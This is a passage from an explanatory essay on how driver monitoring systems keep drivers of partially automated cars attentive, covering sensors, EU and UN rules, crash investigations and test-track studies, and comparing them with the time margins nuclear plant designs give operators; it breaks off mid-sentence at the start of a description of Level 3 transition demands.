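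Carmakers can copy the railway devices more easily than they can copy the crew. A car could ask its driver to press a button every 30 seconds, but at 110 km/h it would travel more than 900 metres between requests, and drivers could learn to respond without looking up. Shorter intervals would require more presses and still not show where the driver was looking, which is one reason carmakers have turned to driver monitoring systems that track the head and eyes.

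The last stage of escalation is also harder in a car. A train can usually brake to a halt while signals hold back the traffic behind it, and a ship's alarm can call the captain. A car has no second driver to call, and if it stops in a motorway lane, the driver behind may also be inattentive and hit it.

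## Monitoring the driver's hands and eyes

A driver monitoring system infers from a driver's hands, head or eyes whether the driver is paying attention. It does part of the job of a control-room colleague, but it can't ask the driver questions and relies mostly on posture.

These systems change where drivers look and put their hands, but it is less certain that they make drivers more ready to step in. In a 2018 experiment on a test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

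### Sensing the hands

The cheapest method uses a sensor that most cars with power steering already have, which measures the torque the driver applies to the steering wheel. While the car steers itself, small torques that the motor did not produce suggest that someone is holding the wheel.

This method misjudges drivers who hold the wheel without turning it. A hand pulling down on the left side of the rim turns the wheel left, and an equal pull on the right side cancels it. A careful driver with both hands resting evenly on the wheel may therefore produce almost no torque, and the car may prompt the driver to hold the wheel anyway.

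A touch sensor in the steering wheel rim detects the change in electrical capacitance when skin comes close, so the driver doesn't have to push on the wheel. But neither this sensor nor one that requires a push can detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone.

Cabrall and colleagues reviewed seven carmakers' systems from around 2017 and found that most used steering to infer the driver's attention. Only General Motors used a driver-facing camera.

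### Tracking the head and eyes

A camera-based system typically works as follows:

1. Infrared lamps, which the driver can't see, light the driver's face so that the camera also works at night.
2. Software finds the face in the image and estimates which way the head is turned.
3. It locates the pupils and the lamps' reflections on the surface of the eyes, and uses the distance between them to estimate where the driver is looking.
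4. It matches this direction to a zone of the car, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the central screen.
5. It measures how long the driver looks away from the zones that matter for driving, and warns the driver when this exceeds a limit.

Simpler systems measure only the direction of the head and treat it as the direction of gaze, so they miss a driver who keeps facing forward and lowers only the eyes. The camera can also measure how far the eyelids are open. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time, usually over a minute, that the eyes are at least 80 percent closed.

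Timing each glance separately misses drivers who look away often but briefly. In 2009 Kircher and Ahlström described an alternative that keeps a running score of up to two seconds. The score falls by one for each second the driver looks away and rises by one for each second the driver looks at the road, apart from some short built-in delays. The driver counts as distracted when the score reaches zero.

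Suppose a driver looks at a screen for 1.5 seconds, at the road for half a second, and then at the screen again. B falls from 2 to 0.5, recovers to 1, and reaches zero one second into the second glance at the screen. A system that warned only after three continuous seconds of looking away would not react to either glance.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose a driver is distracted in 2 percent of the moments that a monitor checks. The monitor detects 95 percent of those moments and wrongly reports distraction in 2 percent of the others. The share of its reports that are correct is

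(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.49

So about half of the monitor's reports of inattention are false, even though it is right about 98 percent of the time. The false share rises as the driver becomes more attentive, so careful drivers have the most reason to resent the warnings and switch them off.

Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before warning, but a driver who has looked away from the road then travels further before being warned. Missed lapses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because a driver can complain about a false alarm, but nobody may learn of a missed lapse unless the car crashes.

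Even sharper cameras would still miss drivers who daydream with their eyes on the road.

### From warning to lockout

A single warning may not be enough, so many systems escalate their warnings. Cabrall and colleagues used owners' videos to work out roughly how Tesla's Autopilot did this in about 2017. The table adds how far a car would travel at 110 km/h after the first message, a request to hold the wheel.

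| Seconds after the first message | What the car did | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The edge of the instrument display pulsed white | 60 m |
| 15 | Two beeps | 460 m |
| 25 | Two pairs of beeps | 760 m |
| 30 | Continuous beeps, gradual slowing, and no more automatic steering for the rest of the drive | 920 m |
| 37 | Hazard lights came on | 1,130 m |

Tesla's system escalated through the most stages of any in the review. Volvo's gave a single warning that did not escalate, and Infiniti's appeared not to react to driver disengagement.

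At 30 seconds, Tesla's system slowed the car, which protects a driver who has fallen ill or asleep, much as a vigilance device brakes a train. It also locked the driver out of automatic steering. This penalises someone who could have responded and did not, and is meant to affect how that person behaves on the next drive.

### Europe's distraction warning

Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has had to warn a driver who looks down for too long. The rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, has applied to new types of car since July 2024, according to the UK government. It covers ordinary driving as well as partial automation.

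The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). They concentrate on an area that starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and normally excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. A phone in the driver's lap and most central screens are in this area.

| Speed | Longest look at the lower area before a warning |
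|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds |
| 20 km/h or more | 6 seconds |

The limits can rise by 1.5 seconds in conditions that make detection harder, if the carmaker has declared those conditions. The warning must combine a visual signal with sound or something the driver can feel, and it can intensify until the driver looks up.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 126 metres in 3.5 seconds and 181 metres in 5 seconds. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (2006), which filmed people in everyday traffic, looking away from the road for a total of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The European limit is well above that two-second threshold. A two-second limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also interrupt drivers much more often, and they can turn the warning off.

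The Commission requires carmakers to let drivers switch off the warning or the whole system. Whatever they switch off comes back on the next time the car starts. Carmakers must also minimise false alarms. The system may use a camera to see where the driver is looking, but the Commission forbids it to identify the driver from biometric data.

Several lapses don't trigger the required warning. The lower area excludes anything more than 55 degrees to either side unless the carmaker chooses to include it, so a driver can turn to talk to a passenger for longer than 3.5 seconds without a warning. A driver who keeps alternating between three seconds looking at a screen and one second looking at the road may also never reach the limit, despite looking away 75 percent of the time. Carmakers may add warnings for such patterns but don't have to.

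Approval tests are also easier than real driving. The standard test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard or moustache, though carmakers can include drivers who do. A system can therefore pass and still work less well for a bearded driver in sunglasses.

Countries outside the EU may adopt similar requirements. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation 183, which is based on the European rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

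### Attention rules for partial automation

A car can automatically switch off the distraction warning while it controls both speed and steering, if the automation has an "appropriate" driver monitor of its own. So the 3.5-second limit may not apply when a driver uses a Level 2 system. The clause does not define "appropriate", but UNECE's Regulation 171 sets rules for monitoring drivers in these cars.

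An older UN rule, Regulation 79, had requirements about the driver's hands but not the eyes. A car that was keeping itself in its lane had to show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, and add a sound within 30 seconds.

Under Regulation 171, a driver who lets go of the wheel is physically disengaged, and one who looks away from the areas relevant to driving is visually disengaged. The car first prompts the driver to hold the wheel or look back at those areas, then makes the prompt more urgent, and then alerts the driver to take over. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops itself. Carmakers must also ensure that a driver who is repeatedly disengaged cannot keep using the system on that trip.

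The original version allows up to five seconds before the car has to ask the driver to look at the road, compared with 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more when the driver is steering by hand. The argument for a longer limit is that the automation will usually handle whatever happens in those seconds. But the driver's job is to catch the times when it doesn't, and people tend to look away more when a car steers itself.

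Newer versions of Regulation 171 rely more on monitoring the driver's eyes. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that allow hands-off driving on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group that considers hands-off driving risky. In March 2026 delegates were also working on changes to how a car judges the driver's visual engagement and when it can withhold requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

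Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, goes further than the EU rule in some ways. It cannot ban a car, but carmakers want its five-star rating. Its protocol from 2023 counts a single look away from the road lasting three seconds or more as a long distraction. It also covers repeated glances that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, as when a driver keeps looking back at a screen. The tests include drivers who turn their heads and drivers who move only their eyes.

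The United States has no federal rule that requires Level 2 cars to monitor the driver. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Popa (2026) reports in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* that the European warning took effect in the same week that NHTSA's head questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls. Monitoring drivers and removing manual controls are compatible ideas, because a Level 2 car depends on a human supervisor and a driverless car has none.

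With no federal rule in place, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published its own criteria. They call for monitoring of both the eyes and the hands, warnings through more than one sense, and a lockout for drivers who don't respond. The institute rated 14 systems in March 2024 and judged 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings cover a system's safeguards, not how often cars equipped with it crash.

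### US crash investigations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that carmakers can refuse. It examined a May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

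The board concluded that monitoring torque on the steering wheel did not effectively keep drivers engaged. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to sense engagement. The other five responded, but Tesla had not replied when the board reported in 2020 on another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, where a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier. The driver had been playing a game on his phone, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the final six seconds.

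NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and found patterns it thought relevant in 467 of them. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate when the hazard became visible, and in 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds before impact.

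This is strong evidence that many drivers were not paying attention, because five seconds is long enough for an attentive driver to notice a fire engine. NHTSA's figures show how supervision failed in these crashes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because NHTSA selected crashes and had no count of the times when drivers stepped in successfully.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, its largest recall at the time. NHTSA had found that drivers did not always pay enough attention while Autopilot's steering was on, according to Malay Mail's *Dutch vehicle authority RDW says no Tesla recall planned in Europe* (2023). To fix this, a software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

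NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update was good enough. Some updated cars had crashed, and NHTSA pointed out that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard like this is least likely to protect the drivers who most need it.

Crashes of this kind have also happened in cars with cameras that monitor the driver. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. The NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations into both crashes. NHTSA reported that Ford designed the system not to react to some stationary objects at 62 mph or more, in order to avoid false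 detections. Drivers may not know that they alone must avoid hitting these objects.

The record since then is harder to interpret. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. FSD is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which can also drive on city streets. Investigators had not confirmed that it was on. If the driver's account is true, the monitor either failed to detect that he was asleep or failed to stop the car in time.

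In November 2026, three more fatal US crashes came to light in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Hill and Parkinson found the reports in partly redacted federal records. US rules count a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so such a report does not show what the driver or the car was doing at impact.

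NHTSA is also examining whether FSD detects when glare or dust impairs its cameras' view, and whether it warns drivers properly. In March 2026 it upgraded this investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars. A monitor that keeps the driver's eyes on the road helps in these conditions only if the driver can see better than the cameras and realises that the system is impaired.

### Stricter monitoring in the Netherlands

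Teslas in Europe and the United States already monitored drivers differently at the time of the 2023 recall. A spokesperson for the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave this as one reason for not planning a recall in Europe. The differences have since grown.

On 10 April 2026, the RDW became the first European authority to approve Tesla's FSD. In its own statement, the RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once. Sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are free, according to an RDW statement quoted in Blik op nieuws' *RDW staat 'zelfrijdende' Tesla toe op Nederlandse wegen*. The RDW also claimed there that continuous, strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance.

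Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who manages type approvals at the RDW, said that the monitor checks whether a person is occupied with driving, not just whether their eyes are open. In Autoblog.nl's *Moet je niet juist meer opletten met Tesla FSD aan*, he compared it to a speed camera inside the car, because drivers who ignore its warnings can lose access to the system for up to a week. The comparison fits the penalty, but a camera can detect only signs of whether the driver is occupied with driving, such as where they look and whether they are holding a phone.

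The RDW approved a stricter version of the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, on 16 November 2026, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. It will warn inattentive drivers earlier and will immediately record a full violation, or strike, if a driver is distracted during a manoeuvre. Drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h and must use a control on the wheel to confirm that they want to go faster than the system suggests.

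The RDW tested the changes on its track and on public roads and found no negative effects, according to IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*. Such tests can show that the software works as intended, but not how owners will behave after several months. Ten other EU countries recognise the Dutch approval, and a vote on approving the system across the EU was expected in December.

In the United States, by contrast, Tesla has relied on the cabin camera since 2024 and let FSD drivers take their hands off the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays a report by the news site Electrek. In late 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would effectively allow drivers to text within a month or two. He later said that whether they could text would depend on the traffic. Texting while driving is illegal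 in nearly every US state, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about texting.

| | Europe, as approved in November 2026 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | On the wheel above 130 km/h | May be off at any speed |
| Warnings | Earlier than before | Relaxed |
| Distraction during a manoeuvre | Counts at once as a full violation | No equivalent reported |
| Software changes | RDW checks significant ones in advance | Tesla certifies its own cars |

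Dropping the requirement to hold the wheel may be reasonable, since torque sensors often warn drivers who are already holding it and a good camera provides more relevant information. Playtech reports that Tesla has improved how it detects where drivers are looking in some US versions. Letting drivers look at a phone is much harder to defend, since a Level 2 system still depends on them to see what it misses.

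Some drivers try to defeat monitors, and the RDW's November approval included further measures against misuse that it did not describe.

In a 2026 letter to the RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, ETSC objected to hands-off driving and questioned the authority's claim that correct use of the system improves road safety. If "correct use" means that the driver always pays attention, the claim leaves out the main risk, which is that the driver stops paying attention.

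The RDW reported in June 2026 that 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven 24 million kilometres with the system without a serious incident (Sterling, *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software*). But the Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, or about 0.1 per 24 million, so a fleet with ordinary human drivers would probably have had no deaths over that distance either. The owners had also used the system for only about 600 kilometres each on average, and complacency takes time to develop.

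### How drivers adapt

Several researchers have filmed people using partial automation in everyday driving. In 2021 Morando and co-workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot. Drivers looked more at the road, and less at things unrelated to driving, after they switched it off than before.

An earlier MIT study, published by Fridman and co-workers in 2019, was more reassuring. They examined more than 110,000 miles that 21 Tesla owners had driven with Autopilot. They concluded from how the drivers took over in difficult situations that they had remained functionally vigilant, meaning attentive when it mattered. However, these were early owners who knew they were being filmed, and 21 careful people could drive this far without meeting the rare failure that a driver is unprepared for.

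Habits also change as drivers get used to the automation. The IIHS and MIT lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for a month. By the end, those with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove the same car without automation. The ratios are uncertain with so few drivers, but the pattern matches what happens to people who supervise other reliable machines.

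In 2024 the IIHS published a study of how drivers respond to attention warnings. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. The driver already had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them.

The drivers quickly learned to respond to the warnings. Most ended within about three seconds, when the driver nudged the wheel. Warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder became 64 percent less common after the first week.

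But as the weeks passed, the same drivers spent about a quarter more of the time around warnings doing something else, looking away or driving with both hands off the wheel. They seem to have learned how long they had before the warnings escalated. A supervisor who looked only at the number of escalated warnings would have thought these drivers were improving.

The study used 2020 cars that monitored steering-wheel torque, so drivers might form different habits with a camera. It is harder to avoid a camera's warnings without looking up. In tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2022, cars with cameras warned inattentive drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than cars that monitored only the steering wheel. Drivers may still learn a camera's limits and look up just long enough to reset the timer.

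In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, found little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented more crashes than automatic emergency braking and similar features already did. This could be because good monitoring offsets the harm from inattention, or because the automation has little effect on crashes either way.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

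*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo that examined what happens when reminders work well. The 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost faultlessly while following another vehicle.

The researchers tried two common remedies. They gave drivers explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. They also reminded drivers to look at the road and, in some conditions, to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders were effective at getting drivers to do these things.

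After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front suddenly moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car to some drivers and a garbage bag to others. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to steer or brake.

Of the 76 drivers in the main analysis, 21 (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. None of the 21 had fallen asleep or looked at a phone, and some had their hands on the wheel.

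Victor and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of expectations. After half an hour of smooth driving, the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and by the time they realised it would not, they had no room left to avoid it. On this account, engagement requires understanding that action is needed, which neither a camera nor a torque sensor measures.

A later analysis of the same 76 drivers supports the explanation. In 2021 Pipkorn and co-workers timed each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, first steering and first braking. Drivers who crashed reached every stage later, and some never touched the wheel. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust that the car would avoid the obstacle. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how they responded.

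That last result weakens the case for the Dutch rule about hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, at least as a way of keeping drivers engaged. Holding the wheel could still help with other failures, such as the one in the Delft experiment on shared control, where the car swerved and a driver could feel the error through the wheel. Drivers would feel no such error if the car simply kept going towards an obstacle.

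The 28 percent may not apply directly to roads. People on a test track may trust the car more than they would in traffic because they assume the researchers will not let them come to harm. Some drivers may also have judged that a garbage bag was safer to hit than to avoid. Each driver experienced only one failure, after a short period of nearly perfect automation. Owners have months to learn what their cars can't do, though the cars rarely make mistakes during that time.

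A monitor might still detect some of these drivers in advance. In 2019 Tivesten and co-workers compared how the drivers had behaved before the obstacle appeared. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road too little, to respond slowly to reminders, or to stare at the centre of the road without looking around. A simple gaze timer would classify the last group as highly attentive. The researchers already knew which drivers had crashed when they found these patterns, so the method would need to be tested on new drivers.

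### Compliance and engagement

Complying with a monitor means giving its sensor the required input, such as a touch or a glance. A driver can do this without being engaged. In the Tesla study, drivers complied faster each week while also doing more things unrelated to driving. The Volvo drivers complied almost perfectly, but many failed to act.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that compliance still helps a great deal. A driver looking at the road is much more likely to see a hazard than one reading a message. Most of the Volvo drivers did avoid the obstacle. In more than half of the Tesla crashes for which NHTSA had suitable data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and a warning that made the drivers look up would have given many of them time to brake.

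Escalation and lockout also give drivers a reason to change their habits, because they can lose the system for a week for inattention that did not cause a crash. The fall in escalated warnings shows that drivers respond to consequences. Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS research, considered escalating reminders very effective at changing behaviour, but wanted better safeguards to make sure that the change made drivers more attentive.

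The habits drivers learn therefore depend on what the system penalises. If it locks drivers out only after they ignore several warnings, they learn to respond to warnings promptly. The Dutch version records a violation as soon as it detects distraction during a manoeuvre, which gives drivers a reason to look up before any warning. Nobody has yet published data on whether it works.

A lockout also makes the least attentive drivers steer and brake by hand, even though some of them will be just as distracted without the automation. For a drowsy driver at night, losing automatic steering could be more dangerous than keeping it, so the car should get the driver to stop and rest before it turns off the automation.

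Drivers may also come to rely on the monitor. Someone who has learned that the car will beep after they look away for a few seconds can wait for the beep before looking up, and will take silence to mean that all is well. Bainbridge saw the same problem with alarm systems in process plants.

Carmakers and regulators could test for engagement more directly by copying the Volvo experiment. They would let people drive with a system long enough to trust it, present an obstacle that the system ignores, and count how many drivers avoid hitting it. Such a test is expensive, has to take place on a closed track or in a simulator, and can surprise each driver only once. Approval tests mostly time how long a dummy or a test driver can look at the gear lever before the car beeps, which is much cheaper.

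## How long the system can manage without a human

Driver monitoring is meant to make a person step in sooner, whereas nuclear designers mostly give the person more time. In a nuclear plant, the protection system handles the first seconds and minutes of an accident, and operators handle what develops more slowly. Partial driving automation reverses these roles, because the car does the slow, routine work and the driver has to respond quickly.

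This difference is a serious objection to borrowing ideas from control rooms. If plants are safe mainly because nobody has to act quickly, their displays and hold points may matter much less than the time operators have to use them. In that case, a carmaker who copied the displays without giving drivers more time to respond would leave out the more important safeguard.

### The grace period

The grace period is the time after a disturbance during which a design needs no human action to stay safe. A person can serve as the backup only if

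G ≥ t₁ + t₂ + t₃

where G is the grace period, t₁ is the time the person takes to notice the problem, t₂ the time to work out what to do, and t₃ the time to do it.

A long grace period makes a lapse in attention less harmful, though it doesn't keep anyone attentive. If an operator falls asleep just before a fault and wakes 20 minutes later, a 30-minute grace period still leaves 10 minutes to diagnose the fault and act. A 10-minute grace period would have ended 10 minutes before he woke. If a driver has only two seconds to respond, a single glance at a phone can take up all of that time.

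### Germany's 30-minute rule

German design rules required automatic systems to keep a reactor safe for the first 30 minutes after any accident the design had to cover, without needing manual action. This was a general rule, and regulators could accept exceptions that a plant justified. For some external events, such as an aircraft crash, the newest German plants had emergency systems that could run for about ten hours without operators. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

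Under the rule, a plant's safety cannot depend on operators acting during the grace period, but they may still act during it. A crew that misreads the plant can do harm in half an hour, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling. Plants therefore also need training or interlocks that keep operators from acting too hastily.

The rule exists because people under stress make unreliable decisions when they have to act fast. It does not address the separate aim of keeping operators attentive during normal running.

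### The US time standard

US engineers have used a more detailed approach. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set tests for deciding whether operators could perform a safety action or the protection system had to do it. If the design could not give operators enough time, engineers had to automate the action or redesign the system.

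*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the times in the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8. The design has to allow more time for rarer events.

| Type of event | Expected frequency per reactor-year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + n |
| Infrequent | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + n |
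| Limiting fault | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + n |

Here n is the number of separate manipulations the action requires. For one manipulation, the totals are 7, 14 and 26 minutes. An action with four manipulations after a limiting fault would need 20 + 5 + 4 = 29 minutes, close to the German figure of 30 minutes.

Diagnosis accounts for 20 of the 26 minutes allowed after a limiting fault, and each extra switch or valve adds only one minute. According to Lee and colleagues, the times are based on 1984 simulator measurements and are estimates at the 95 percent level, not averages, so they should be long enough for nearly all crews. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory collected similar data by recording 24 groups of operators from three utilities in ten exercises on a boiling water reactor simulator. A crew on a quiet night may still be slower than one expecting a fault in a simulator.

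The times are minimums that a design must provide before engineers can count on an operator's action in their safety analysis. According to a description of an earlier edition on GlobalSpec, they are not predictions of how fast operators will act, nor requirements for training or staffing. One stated intention is to avoid overburdening operators.

The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2024. It covers how to identify manual actions that have a time limit, calculate and validate the time they need, and track them afterwards. Tracking matters because the spare time for an action can shrink gradually, for example if a new procedure adds steps but the deadline stays the same.

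### One leak with two time limits

Korean safety analyses assume that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes, whatever the event. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, consider this too cautious for common events. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries some of the reactor's coolant away for cleaning.

Korean plants classify this break as moderately frequent and assume that 30 minutes pass before anyone stops the leak. System 80, the American design on which they are based, classifies it as infrequent, and the NRC allowed its designers to assume that operators would act after 10 minutes. Under ANSI/ANS-58.8, the minimum time for one manipulation would be 7 minutes for a moderately frequent event and 14 for an infrequent one, so the NRC had accepted a shorter time for System 80 than the standard would give.

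If the leak runs at a steady rate, 30 minutes of inaction releases about four times as much coolant as 7 minutes. Assuming a faster response therefore increases the plant's calculated margin against its safety limit. This extra margin exists only in the analysis, since the pipe and the operators are the same as before, and the plant now depends on those operators to act sooner. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that someone would first have to verify that the standard suits the Korean plants, and that the alarm procedures would need to be clearer.

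### Events that do not wait

Some older plants did not give their operators a comfortable margin of time. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, on a safety issue the agency identified in 1978, existing designs relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some pressurised water reactors, operators also had to adjust the emergency cooling after a pipe broke. The emergency pumps first drew water from a storage tank, and before it ran dry, operators had to switch them by hand to the spilled water at the bottom of the containment building.

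The time operators have to make the switch depends on the size of the break. Suppose, for illustration, that the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres. A large break that makes the pumps draw one cubic metre a second would give operators 20 minutes, while a small break that needs a tenth of that flow would give them more than three hours.

A fire can also use up the available time, because an operator may have to walk to equipment elsewhere in the plant and work it by hand. Under guidance for the NRC on manual actions during fires, plants should show that these actions are feasible and reliable, with time among the criteria.

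Some problems develop even faster. In 2010, staff at Arkansas Nuclear One in the United States did not properly complete a transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025, *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*).

Mascherona and colleagues regard such handovers as a major hazard of automation in their own right. They list ways a handover can go wrong: the request for help comes too late, the person takes over before understanding the plant's state, or the person doesn't finish taking over. A long grace period helps with a late request, but it doesn't prevent mistakes during a handover the operator chose to begin, so the protection system has to cover those.

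Plants therefore do have some tasks that operators must complete in minutes or less. The comparison with cars still holds because plant designers have to identify those tasks and either show that operators have time for them or automate them. A carmaker can sell a Level 2 system that leaves the driver two seconds to act and still comply with the rules.

### Seventy-two hours without operators

Newer designs aim for days instead of minutes. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025) claims that the company's small boiling water reactor needs no operator action for 72 hours after a design basis accident (one the design has to cover). It also claims that operators would not have to monitor critical safety functions for the purpose of acting soon after such an accident.

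A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down because the products of fission keep decaying and giving off heat. A standard rough formula for this decay heat is

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year at full power, it gives about 6 percent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour and 0.3 percent after 72 hours.

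For a reactor that normally produces 1,000 megawatts of heat, removing the decay heat by boiling water takes about 12 tonnes in the first 30 minutes and 510 tonnes in the first 72 hours. The second period is 144 times as long but needs only about 42 times as much water, because the heat keeps falling. A large pool in the right place can therefore give operators days before they need to act.

The BWRX-300 uses isolation condensers to move heat from the reactor into a pool of water. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes in the pool, condenses, and runs back down by gravity, so the system needs no pumps while it is operating.

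Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the NRC, distinguish passive features like these from inherent ones. An inherent feature comes from the physics of the reactor. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the chain reaction slows as the reactor heats up, without any equipment. A passive feature uses gravity or natural circulation but still depends on pipes and valves that people designed, built and maintained. A worker who leaves a valve in the wrong position during maintenance can disable the feature months before anyone needs it.

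Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in Japan also had isolation condensers. When the tsunami cut off power in March 2011, the condensers' valves were closed. Managers directing the response believed for hours that the condensers were still cooling the reactor, and the core melted. Engineers have since designed condensers that start when the plant loses power, but the case shows that a passive system still needs someone who can tell whether it is working.

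The 72 hours also apply only to accidents that the designers considered. GE Hitachi's figure is a claim in a document it submitted for regulators to assess. After 72 hours, people may need to refill pools or restore power, though by then they can bring help from elsewhere.

### Reactors that rely on no human action

Some designers of advanced reactors go further and say that their plants will stay safe without any human action. Operators of such a plant can still make mistakes, such as closing the wrong valve. Dickerson and colleagues report that the usual methods of dividing work between people and machines may not suffice for these designs, and that reviewers may also need to test how well the designs withstand human mistakes.

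Part 53, the NRC's newer framework, accommodates these plants but does not let them run unattended. The final rule replaces the fixed crew table with a staffing plan for each design and adds a category of generally licensed operators. In its 2024 proposal, the NRC intended this category for plants that could deal with accidents without relying on human action. Operators at those plants would qualify through an NRC-approved company programme instead of each applying to the agency for a licence. Plants that do rely on human action would still need individually licensed operators.

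The reasoning is that operators need less scrutiny if their mistakes or absence cannot cause a serious release of radiation. This depends on the claim about the design being correct, so the analysis behind that claim needs more scrutiny instead.

These changes could make it harder to keep operators engaged. Boring (2023), in *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, expects their work to shift from controlling the plant to mainly monitoring it, and their training to take months instead of years. A single person at a workstation might replace a crew, and one crew might look after several reactors. Boring still thinks no level of automation is likely to remove the need for people to monitor or supervise. He calls these shifts speculative, and most of the plants do not exist yet.

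A lapse of attention at such a plant would matter far less than at an older one, because hours or days could pass before anyone had to act. The greater worry is that if something happens that the designers did not foresee, the person in charge may have little training and no experience of running the plant by hand.

### A similar scale for cars

Cars can also be ranked by how long they manage without a human.

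| Type of automation | Who handles a sudden hazard | Time the driver can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Partial (Level 2) | The driver, with some help from automatic emergency braking | None |
| Conditional (Level 3) | The car | Usually at least ten seconds after a request |
| High (Level 4) | The car | No limit, because the car can stop by itself |

The ten seconds come from UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When the regulation took effect in 2021, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

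When the car needs the driver back, it issues a transition demand. The process is as follows:

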